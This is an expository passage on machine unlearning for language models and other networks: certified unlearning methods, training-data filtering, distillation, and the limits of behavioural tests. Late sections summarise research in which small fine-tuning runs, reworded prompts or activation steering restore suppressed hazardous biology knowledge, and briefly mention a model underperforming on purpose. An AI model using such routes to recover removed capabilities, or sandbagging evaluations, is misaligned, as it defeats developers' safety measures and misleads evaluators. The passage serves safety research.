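A small model can tolerate this noise. If a logistic regression predicts the length of stay from 20 measurements and its weights are around 1, the noise changes each weight by roughly a tenth, and most predictions stay the same.

A typical weight in a large language model is only a few hundredths, so the noise is several times larger than the weight it is added to. Each number that a layer produces is a sum of thousands of products. Random errors partly cancel in such a sum, so their total grows with the square root of the number of terms. With 4,096 inputs of size 1, the noise contributes about $64 \times 0.097 \approx 6.2$, while weights of around 0.02 contribute about 1.3 if their signs are mixed. The noise is then about five times as strong as the signal, and dozens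 of further layers add noise of their own, so the model would produce gibberish.

A tighter proof would allow less noise, but 0.01 is already a generous assumption. Spread evenly over nine billion weights, it is a difference of about one ten-millionth in each.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues found a way to certify unlearning without assuming anything about the shape of the loss. Their procedure first scales down the trained weights if their total length exceeds a limit $C_0$, so that no two starting models can be more than $2C_0$ apart. It then fine-tunes the model on the retain set with the update

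$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\left(\mathrm{clip}(g_t) + \lambda x_t\right) + \xi_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient on the retain set and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a second limit, $C_1$, which restricts how far apart one step can move two models. The term $\lambda x_t$ pulls all weights slightly towards zero, which brings any two models closer together. The random noise $\xi_t$ masks the remaining difference. After enough steps, an observer can hardly tell whether the procedure started from the original model or from a retrained one.

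The developer can then use ordinary fine-tuning to recover accuracy. This cannot weaken the guarantee as long as it uses only the retain set, because changing a model without using the deleted data cannot make the model's origin easier to detect.

The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. Mu and Klabjan consider this the weaker standard.

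On networks with millions of weights, the noise damages the model as the calculation above predicts. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and had not recovered after 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that this kind of analysis requires a minimum amount of noise at every step, however many steps the developer takes, though a different proof might require less.

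They argue that the original guarantee is too strong to be useful, because it holds for any two starting points and fixes the number of steps in advance. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning runs for 1,000 steps from the trained model, and that the result falls short of 80 per cent accuracy in only 5 per cent of runs. At epsilon 1, a model that started from random weights would then fall short in at most about 14 per cent of runs after the same 1,000 steps. The developer could therefore have retrained a good model from scratch in the same time. A method with this guarantee cannot ensure both good accuracy and a substantial saving in time over retraining.

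Dolgova and Stich instead divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so that each step does less harm. They also replace the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, their method took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. Test accuracy was 83.4 per cent, against 86.1 for the retrained model.

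The estimate is the weak point. To obtain it, Dolgova and Stich trained ten pairs of models and measured the distance between the two models in each pair. One was trained with a set of deleted records and the other without it, using the same random choices. If each of those 20 runs took as long as retraining, the calibration would take about 15 hours, which the 0.85-minute figure does not include. A developer could reuse the result for similar deletions, but not for very different ones.

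Ten pairs are also too few to show that the probability of failure is very small. Even if all ten distances were below the chosen limit, a standard calculation at 95 per cent confidence could not rule out that a quarter of all pairs exceed it. Dolgova and Stich set delta at one in 100,000, and they accept that the certificate holds only if the models are as close as estimated. If the estimate later proves too low, a developer can recalculate epsilon for the finished model without rerunning the procedure, but the new value may be too high to protect the patient.

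### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Many unlearning experiments include a simple baseline that continues training the finished model without the deleted data. Neel and colleagues proved guarantees for a version of this, Descent-to-Delete, on convex models. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) starts from an earlier checkpoint instead. If training took $T$ steps, the method returns to the weights after step $T-K$ and reruns the last $K$ steps on the retain set. It then adds noise once, at the end.

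Rewinding helps because two training runs that start from the same weights, one with the letter and one without, drift apart gradually, so their earlier checkpoints are closer together. The method works on a network trained in the ordinary way, provided the developer kept the checkpoint, and the proof does not need a convex loss.

The original version calculates every step from the entire dataset, which is impractical for large models. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch. Mu and Klabjan extended both methods to this kind of training in *Descend or Rewind?*. If the training keeps the weights within a fixed region, their bound on the average distance between the rewound and retrained models for a convex loss is

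$$\Sigma = \frac{2\eta G m (T-K)}{n},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ the largest possible gradient, $m$ the number of deleted records and $n$ the size of the dataset. For one letter in 10,000, with a learning rate of 0.01, gradients of at most 1 and 10,000 training steps, rewinding halfway gives a bound of 0.01. The hospital would save half the training steps.

But 0.01 is now only an average, and the certificate has to hold in all but a tiny fraction of cases. If nothing else is known, a distance that averages 0.01 could reach 1,000 once in 100,000 runs. Mu and Klabjan's formula therefore divides the noise by delta. The standard deviation rises from 0.097 to about 9,700 per weight, which would ruin even a small model. A larger delta would reduce the noise but let the certificate fail more often.

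The bound is much worse for neural networks, because their loss is not convex and two runs can drift apart exponentially. If the slope can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the bound becomes

$$\Sigma = \frac{2Gm\left((1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K\right)}{nL}.$$

With $L$ at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{39}$. Real models do not end up that far apart, but the proof does not rule it out. Fewer or shorter training steps reduce the bound, but it reaches zero only when $K$ equals $T$, which means retraining from the beginning.

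Mu and Klabjan's main experiments therefore compare the two procedures without noise, and the resulting models are not certified. One experiment used real intensive-care records to predict whether patients would stay in hospital for more than a week. Rewinding moved the network closer to the retrained one and made it less accurate on the deleted patients, without changing its accuracy on the others. Continuing from the finished model moved the network away from both the original and the retrained one and improved its accuracy on all patients, including the deleted ones.

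In a second experiment, a larger network classified faces by gender. Continued training barely changed it, apparently because it was stuck at a flat point of the loss. Rewinding reduced accuracy on the deleted faces but hardly moved the weights closer to those of the retrained network. This is evidence that rewinding makes a better starting point, but it does not certify either network.

### When a whole topic leaves

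Deletion requests rarely cover a random sample of the data. Six relatives may withdraw from a hospital's dataset because they share a hereditary disease, or people in one country may gain a right to deletion that others lack. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge deletes every document on the subject.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) examines how well the Newton step works when deletions change the distribution of the training data. If the deleted records resemble the rest, the weights that minimise the loss move only a little, and one step gets close to them. If the deleted records all concern one topic, the remaining data differ from the original, the minimising weights move further, and the curvature at the old weights is a poor guide to the new ones. The upper bound on the remaining error then becomes very loose,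 and the procedure has to add more noise to cover it.

Guo and Cao deleted biased samples from two standard image collections and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. On handwritten digits, Chuan Guo and colleagues' method reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, against 96.3 per cent for the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, Binchi Zhang and colleagues' version reached 69.2 per cent, against 78.4 per cent. The loss of accuracy increased as the remaining data became less like the original.

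Their remedy is to take several shorter Newton steps and recalculate the slope and curvature after each. They also limit the length of each step to keep it within a trust region, the area where the estimate is reliable. This reduced the loss on CIFAR-10 from 9.3 points to 3.2. The two retrained baselines also differed by 1.6 points, which Guo and Cao acknowledge may explain part of the improvement. Their networks had only three layers, so the experiment doesn't show how the remedy would perform on a language model.

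The noise needed for a certificate can therefore depend heavily on which records a developer deletes. A method that loses little accuracy when the developer deletes a random 10 per cent of the data may lose much more when the same number of deleted records all concern one disease.

### Language models prepared for deletion

Unlike RMU and NPO, Al Mahmud and colleagues' DP2Unlearning offers a formal guarantee for language models. The developer first trains a base model under differential privacy, so that no record can influence it much, and keeps it indefinitely. The developer then fine-tunes a copy on the original, unprotected text and releases that copy. When somebody asks for erasure, the developer discards the released model and fine-tunes a new copy of the base model without the deleted text. The deleted text can then affect the new model only through the base model, where differential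 privacy limits its influence.

Al Mahmud and colleagues tested two ways to protect the base model. One adds noise to the gradients during training, but it was too computationally demanding for them to use on the larger of their two models. The other changes the training text, replacing mainly noun phrases with randomly chosen words of similar meaning. A hospital could use the second method on its letters and leave public text, such as encyclopaedia articles, unchanged.

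The researchers took two existing models, Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B, which has seven billion weights, and trained them further on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. With epsilon set at 1, removing 10 of the 200 authors from Llama2-7B took 45 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for repeating the further training without them. The resulting model scored 0.532 for general usefulness, compared with 0.571 for the retrained model. On Phi-1.5B, removal took about 17 minutes instead of 33, and the score fell from 0.538 to 0.522.

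Training the larger model for release took 2 hours and 43 minutes, about an hour more than ordinary training. Each deletion saves 51 minutes, so the developer saves time overall from the second request onwards.

The guarantee is much weaker for a person than for a single record. Epsilon is 1 for one record, but TOFU has 20 records about each author, so epsilon rises to 20 when one author is removed. An outcome could then be up to 485 million times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Al Mahmud and colleagues note that the inventors of differential privacy consider values above 10 too weak.

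With word replacement, epsilon can also add up within a single document. If epsilon is 1 for each replacement and a medical letter contains 50 replaced terms, the total for the letter is 50. Keeping the total low would require a far smaller epsilon for each word, so the replacements would preserve much less of the meaning.

The experiment also suggests that the protected stage taught the models very little. On a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct wording, Phi scored 0.45 before any training on the fictitious authors, 0.42 after protected training, and nearly 1 only after fine-tuning on the unprotected text. The base model apparently made that fine-tuning faster, which explains the saving.

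A language model trained without differential privacy cannot acquire the guarantee once it is in use, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) observes. This also limits the result for Llama2-7B. The certificate covers the 4,000 TOFU records that Al Mahmud and colleagues added, but none of the text Meta had already trained the model on.

### The largest certified models

Llama2-7B is the largest model certified by these methods, but its certificate requires a specially protected base model and covers only the added text. The largest certified models trained in the ordinary way are Dolgova and Stich's image classifiers, which have about 4 to 11 million weights, and their certificates depend on the estimated distance. A language model with nine billion weights is about 800 times larger than the biggest of these classifiers.

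Exact deletion can reach further because it leaves no error for noise to hide. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) presents a method of exact deletion for language models with billions of weights. If the hospital kept the general-purpose model it started from, it can more simply repeat the fine-tuning on the other 9,999 letters, which takes little compute and achieves an epsilon and delta of zero. A company that used a patient's letter in the original training of a large language model has no such starting point unless it saved a checkpoint from before the letter was used.

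## Why removing the data need not remove the capability

The terms of a certificate have exact consequences for capabilities they don't mention, such as diagnosing a disease or designing a weapon, because anyone who tests a model computes the score from the model itself.

### From the certificate to a test score

Let $T(M)$ be the score of a model $M$ on some test, and let $t$ be the pass mark. The definition of certified unlearning holds for every set of models, so it holds for the set of all models that pass. If $M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_r$ the retrained one, then

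$$\Pr[T(M_u) \ge t] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(M_r) \ge t] + \delta.$$

At epsilon 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65. If delta is negligible and retraining produces a model that passes in 1 per cent of runs, unlearning produces a passing model in at most 1.65 per cent of runs.

The definition also applies to the set of models that fail the test. If retraining produces a failing model in 1 per cent of runs, unlearning does so in at most 1.65 per cent, so the unlearned model passes in at least 98.35 per cent. The certificate therefore guarantees that unlearning preserves a capability the retrained model has, as well as removing one it lacks. The percentages are shares of runs of the whole procedure, not of questions answered correctly.

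The guarantee is weaker when retraining gives mixed results. If half of all retrained models pass, the two inequalities together allow the unlearned model to pass with any probability between 30 and 70 per cent. A large epsilon also makes the guarantee useless. At epsilon 5, up to 99.3 per cent of unlearned models may have an ability that only 1 per cent of retrained models have.

The derivation holds for any test, even one in which the examiner trains the model further. In a relearning test, the examiner trains a model briefly and checks whether it regains lost knowledge faster than a model could learn it for the first time. How fast the knowledge returns depends only on the model and the examiner's procedure, so the certificate covers this test too. If retrained models almost never have an ability, even in hidden form, a certified model with a small epsilon almost never has it either.

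The capability is guaranteed to survive only if the certificate compares the unlearned model with an ordinary retrained one. Sekhari and colleagues' definition does not make this comparison.

### One letter fewer

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 40 letters about strangers who have the patient's disease, and counts a pass as naming the disease for at least 30 of them. Several of the other 9,999 letters mention the disease, as did some of the text that trained the general-purpose model, so retraining without the patient's letter still produces a passing model 99 times in 100. At epsilon 0.5, the unlearned model passes at least 98.35 per cent of the time, so the hospital can prove that the model will very likely keep the ability.

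The hospital may also lawfully keep the capability, because the patient's right to erasure does not ordinarily cover general medical knowledge. A more thorough unlearning method would make no difference. If it made the model fail the test, the model would fail far more often after unlearning than after retraining without the patient's data, and the method would violate the certificate.

But if the patient's letter was the only text about the disease used in either stage of training, the retrained model would fail, and the certificate would guarantee that the unlearned model almost always fails too.

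### What the forget set would have to contain

Removing an ability this way requires a forget set so large that a model retrained without that data would fail the test. For the disease, the hospital would start with the letters of every patient who has it, then add letters that describe the symptoms without naming the disease and relatives' letters that mention it under family history. It would also need to include the textbook chapters and journal articles used to train the general-purpose model, which it has probably never seen. Each addition weakens the certificate or requires more noise.

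Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, because language models can learn from fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a surprising result from Radford's earlier work on GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Its training documents were in English and contained only occasional scraps of French, such as a quoted proverb or joke, yet the model could produce basic French. Removing every French document would have left those scraps in the training data.

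*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. It leaves open whether a dangerous ability could emerge from documents that each pass a filter as harmless. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can omit records that contributed to the ability. A developer can check a forget set by retraining the model without it and testing whether the ability remains. But each check takes a full training run, and if the ability does remain, the test doesn't show which documents the set omitted.

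It is just as hard to specify what a model should keep. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that this is everything outside the target, which nobody can list. They tried to make models forget the 1986 Challenger disaster but keep other facts about the same space shuttle. After training on an earlier dataset, a model treated with RMU revealed 4 per cent of the target facts when asked directly, and 80 per cent when they added indirect questions, such as how long after launch the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Yet the model could no longer identify the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

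Peleg and colleagues then wrote new training questions that marked more finely the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. With these questions, a model treated with NPO revealed 12 per cent of the target facts under at least one form of question, down from 96 per cent, but a model treated with RMU still revealed them all. Describing the boundary better can therefore help a great deal, at least for 25 facts about one event. But Feng and colleagues note that successful unlearning may be impossible if the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept depend on each other.

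### What a model can infer

Bogen and colleagues argue that people who expect unlearning to control what a model can do are confusing two aims, removing training data and suppressing outputs. Neither can substitute for the other. A model may still contain the letter after it stops naming the patient's disease, and retraining it without the letter may not stop it from naming the disease.

Both aims fall short, they argue, because a generative model can produce things that were not in its training data. Developers can remove only information that the training data contain in identifiable pieces, such as a letter or a photograph. But much of what a model can do depends on latent information, meaning patterns that emerge from many pieces together. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included personal photographs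 of Mickey Mouse but no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of the character, and the model could still draw a recognisable Mickey.

In another of their examples, which closely resembles the hospital's case, a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then enters public facts about that person, such as an address, and the model infers the person's state of health. The removal worked as intended, but the person's privacy still suffered. Bogen and colleagues think suppressing the output may be the better remedy in this case.

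Suppression also has gaps. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must contain information about what Spiderman looks like, so the system still holds that information. Users can also supply missing information in their prompts and have the model reason about it. An answer that is harmless on its own may give a user the one missing step in a recipe for a toxic molecule, because a filter on the model cannot account for what the user has found elsewhere.

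Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can sensibly decide which data to remove for a dangerous subject. High-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be excessive. They therefore warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They suggest that regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and accept that the results will be imperfect.

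This argument is convincing about what can be guaranteed. The derivation from the certificate supports part of it, since an unlearned model keeps whatever a retrained one could infer from the remaining data. But experiments are needed to show how well a broad deletion works in practice and how much useful knowledge it removes. Mickey Mouse is also an unusually hard case because his image is so common, while laboratory techniques for altering viruses probably appear in a much smaller share of documents.

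### Removing an ability for its own sake

The case for treating capability removal as a separate aim is that a model able to help someone make a weapon is dangerous no matter whose documents it learned from, and even if a model retrained without those documents could do the same.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) treat the forget set as examples of the knowledge or behaviour to be removed. After unlearning, the system should neither show nor retain what the examples demonstrate. The developer therefore doesn't have to find every document that contributed, but loses the formal guarantee of certified unlearning and has to rely on tests.

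Barez and colleagues think removing a capability is much harder than removing data. They rank what a model learns by how hard it is to trace. Individual training examples are the easiest. General knowledge is harder because it comes from many documents, and knowledge that is safe or dangerous depending on the user is harder still. The hardest are capabilities that combine several basic skills, such as understanding language and reasoning, none of which comes from a particular document. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild it from ordinary programming concepts, and removing those concepts would make the model useless to programmers.

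Removal could also weaken other protections. A model that has had information about a software vulnerability removed may fail to detect it in new code, and so may neither avoid it nor flag it. Security professionals need the same information as attackers, which suggests controlling access to it instead of destroying it. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is most viable for privacy, where the target is specific data, and that developers should look for other ways to control capabilities.

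These objections rest mostly on plausible examples, and they apply more strongly to some subjects than to others. Basic programming concepts could help someone rebuild an exploit, but a model cannot so easily reconstruct the measured result of a laboratory experiment from general principles. A developer might do better to leave that kind of knowledge out of the training data from the start.

### Models that never learned the subject

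In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models received all the text. For others, the researchers filtered out documents that might teach the biology in the WMDP benchmark.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from research papers. It flagged any document containing at least two of them. The stronger version discarded every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of those in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could reinstate them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, even in the most demanding version.

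Blind guessing would score 25 per cent in each of the table's three biology columns. The second column leaves out questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the third, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Training text | WMDP biology, all questions | Without guessable questions | Options not shown | General knowledge |
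|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score at about chance on the third test but above chance on the other two. Their general knowledge hardly suffered, although the filter removed a lot of harmless text. Its terms included "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". On a labelled sample that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant.

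O'Brien and colleagues had no exact list of the documents to remove, and they partly got around this by removing far more than they needed to. Their stronger filter discarded about 43 million documents, whereas the biology forget set from WMDP's developers contains 24,453 papers. In certified unlearning terms, the filtered model is roughly the retrained model for a forget set of 43 million documents. A model certified as close to it would also lose most of this knowledge, but no existing certified method could handle a request that large.

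The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to relearning the missing knowledge as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers tested this by training the filtered models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid the protection in models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text.

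O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run 100 can probably run more. They expect the main obstacle to be the supply of good training documents. WMDP's datasets and questions cover harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge and cost more than $200,000 to produce. A collection of the dangerous knowledge itself might be harder to assemble.

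Filtering the training data did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

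A model connected to a search engine can find such abstracts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this among the limits of anything a developer does during training. This access matters less if users could understand the same pages without help, but a novice with the right paper would lack the ability to read a scientific text and reason about it. The filtered models kept that ability even though they had lost the facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private may have an advantage, because they could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

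The experiment was also limited because the models were weak by current standards and the researchers tested knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. Filtering also seems to work poorly against toxic language and other harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour requires no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small subset of documents.

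Rathi and Radford's follow-up is directly relevant to the hospital because they chose medicine as the subject to remove. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the models could still learn from the rest of a document that mentioned medicine only in passing. They did not train the models to predict medical words. One version left those words in the text, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

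The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Their written answers to common health questions were correct a tenth as often as those of an unfiltered model. An unfiltered model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the blank marker. It needed about one-thirtieth of the computation to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out. Both kinds of filter worked better as models grew, which is encouraging, though the largest model was still small.

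The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered one did, which weakens the worry that a model ignorant of a subject will handle it badly. However, they would be no use to the hospital's doctors. Filtering can remove medicine and keep most of biology, but Rathi and Radford did not try to remove one disease and keep the rest of medicine.

### Moving the behaviour into fresh weights

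Filtering requires a developer to sort all the training text and then train a model from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to start from an existing model instead. They first asked whether it would be enough to make that model behave exactly like one that had never learned the subject.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights had kept something of the language that its outputs no longer showed. A certificate with a small epsilon would rule out such a difference, because its guarantee covers the results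 of any test, including how fast a model relearns.

A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. This suggested a practical method in which the developer suppresses an ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then distils the result, training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs. The new model acquires the behaviour that the old one still shows, but not the ability hidden in the old weights. Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried, including RMU. The result still depends on the model being imitated. In an arithmetic experiment, RMU suppressed multiplication and division less completely than another method and did more damage to addition and subtraction, and the distilled model was less resistant to relearning as a result.

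Distilling into entirely new weights takes about as much work as training a model again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting the new model from a damaged copy of the old one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. When $\alpha$ is 0, the copy is undamaged, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, none of the old weights remain. More damage makes the unlearning more robust but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training text, instead of sorting all of it.

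These figures come from small models and artificial tasks, where the developer knew exactly which ability to remove. Lee and colleagues report that the method also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP. The method adds noise to the weights, as certified methods do, but no proof links the amount of noise to an epsilon. If the hospital used this method to answer the patient's request, it would still have no bound on how much the new model might reveal from the letter.

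## Whether behavioural tests can show that a capability is gone

The EDPB's warning about failed attacks applies to any behavioural test. Repeated failures cannot prove that a model no longer knows something, although a single output can prove that it still does. Most claims that a language model has lost a capability rest on failures, usually a low score on questions it used to answer well.

### What a run of failures proves

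Suppose the hospital asks its model 1,000 questions about the patient and no answer reveals the diagnosis. If each question of this kind has a probability $p$ of revealing it, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{1000}$. By the usual convention, the hospital can rule out any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The largest value it cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05,$$

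which gives $p \approx 0.003$. The hospital can then say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.3 per cent of such questions reveal the diagnosis. In general the limit is about 3 divided by the number of failures, so a limit of one in a million requires three million of them.

This is weak assurance for a medical secret. If the true rate is 0.3 per cent, another 1,000 questions have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the diagnosis at least once, and a program can ask that many in minutes.

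The calculation also assumes independent trials. If the model always outputs the most probable token, asking it the same question 1,000 times produces the same answer each time and counts as one trial. The limit also applies only to the kind of question the hospital asked, and an attacker can look for other kinds. If every question used the patient's name, the result doesn't cover prompts containing the details of an appointment, which worked so well for Ronaghi and colleagues.

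Correct answers also need careful interpretation when they are easy to guess. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, random guessing would score between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent about 95 times in 100. A model that scores 29.9 per cent is therefore doing better than chance, but it may still lack the hazardous knowledge, because the wording of the options gives some answers away.

Even testing a model on every possible input would not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple construction. It starts with any model that passes the test, such as a properly retrained one, and adds to its hidden layer everything that the original model computed there, connected to the output with weights of zero. The enlarged model gives the same output as the retrained one for every input, so any score based on outputs will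 be identical, yet it contains all the original model's internal features. Similarly, when a developer makes an image classifier "forget" cats by deleting the output for "cat", the classifier can no longer label an image as a cat, but its hidden layers are unchanged.

The proof doesn't show that real unlearning methods leave such remains. It also concerns knowledge that no question can elicit, which matters only if somebody can read or change the weights.

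### The case for relying on tests

A model harms a patient or helps an attacker through its outputs. If users can only send questions to a model on the hospital's server, they can't use knowledge that no question can draw out. Deeb and Roger, whose test looks for hidden knowledge, accept that making the knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety.

Other evidence is also scarce. No certified method covers the general training of a large language model, and as Xue and colleagues point out, most machine learning services run on company servers that outsiders cannot inspect. A regulator who receives a complaint may have little evidence except the model's answers. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), AI risk management frameworks increasingly depend on rigorous evaluations. Refusing to accept any test would therefore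 leave many decisions without a basis.

Tests can also be more demanding than a list of direct questions. For each of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues wrote a direct question, a reverse question that gives the fact and asks for the event, and an indirect question that never names the event. They tested 15 versions of each, and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of the 45 revealed it. By this standard, RMU had removed none of the facts, while their new method, JensUn++, left between 0 and 4 per cent of them, depending on the training data. Such a clear difference is useful for choosing between the two methods. But if the 25 facts are a sample of everything the model knew about the disaster, finding none of them still allows up to 11 per cent of the rest to remain.

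Even a large set of prompts can fail to detect knowledge that a model still has. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested models treated with eight unlearning methods on many rewordings of the WMDP biology questions. One kind of altered prompt raised the score of a model treated with the ELM method from about 30 per cent to 57.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the original model. No other method showed a comparable rise, and Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge robustly. But other researchers had already restored most of that knowledge in RMU models by training them on a handful of examples.

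Refusals are also poor evidence that a capability is gone. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to answer "I don't know" refused many questions in conversation but still showed much of the knowledge on multiple-choice questions. A model might also underperform on purpose, and a low score alone would not distinguish this from ignorance.

### Knowledge that returns after a little training

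If a model has only stopped showing its knowledge, a small change to its weights may make it show that knowledge again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights that originally answered 64.4 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They compared the unlearning methods RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such questions.

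| Method | Before further training | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Feng and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, wrongly attribute the 62.4 per cent to examples from the retain set. It came from forget-set examples, which deal with the hazardous subject and so might teach some of it again. After ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly than before. Ten such texts could hardly have taught it 400 answers. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

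RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, although it was meant to protect a model whose refusals had failed. Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's score to 64.7 per cent without changing any weights, by altering its activations as it ran. They used the original model to work out this alteration, but still reached 54.6 per cent without the original model.

*Beyond Forgetting* reports that training an unlearned model on a few texts about one WMDP subject, such as cybersecurity, also restored its knowledge of the other, biology. Training on encyclopaedia text restored neither. The model is unlikely to have relearned biology from cybersecurity papers, which contain no virology, so the training most likely switched off a suppression that covered both subjects.

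Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test specifically to avoid teaching the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the fact if, chance variation aside, it would have produced the same weights had the other year been correct. In symbols,

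$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. Then they train the model on 628 of the facts and test it on another 157. If it answers those correctly, the answers must still have been in the model after unlearning, because the training did not supply them.

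All three unlearning methods tested did badly at removing facts that an eight-billion-weight model had learned in its original training. After the extra training, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of the original model given the same training. This ratio overstates the recovery a little because it includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 64 per cent, an unlearned model at 88 per cent of that would score about 56. Subtracting the 25 points due to guessing from both scores puts the recovered knowledge at about 80 per cent.

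Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was still in a model. They trained a model on invented birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to still be in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, and the test brought it back to 83 per cent.

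Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. With another set of invented birthdays, two of the three methods left the model with less than 35 per cent of its original accuracy after the test, but the third, RMU, again did badly. Little had returned with the first two, since guessing alone would give about 25 per cent if the original model answered nearly every question correctly. This result is encouraging for the hospital, which fine-tuned its model on the patient's letter. It also suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fine-tuned facts, make unlearning look more robust than it is.

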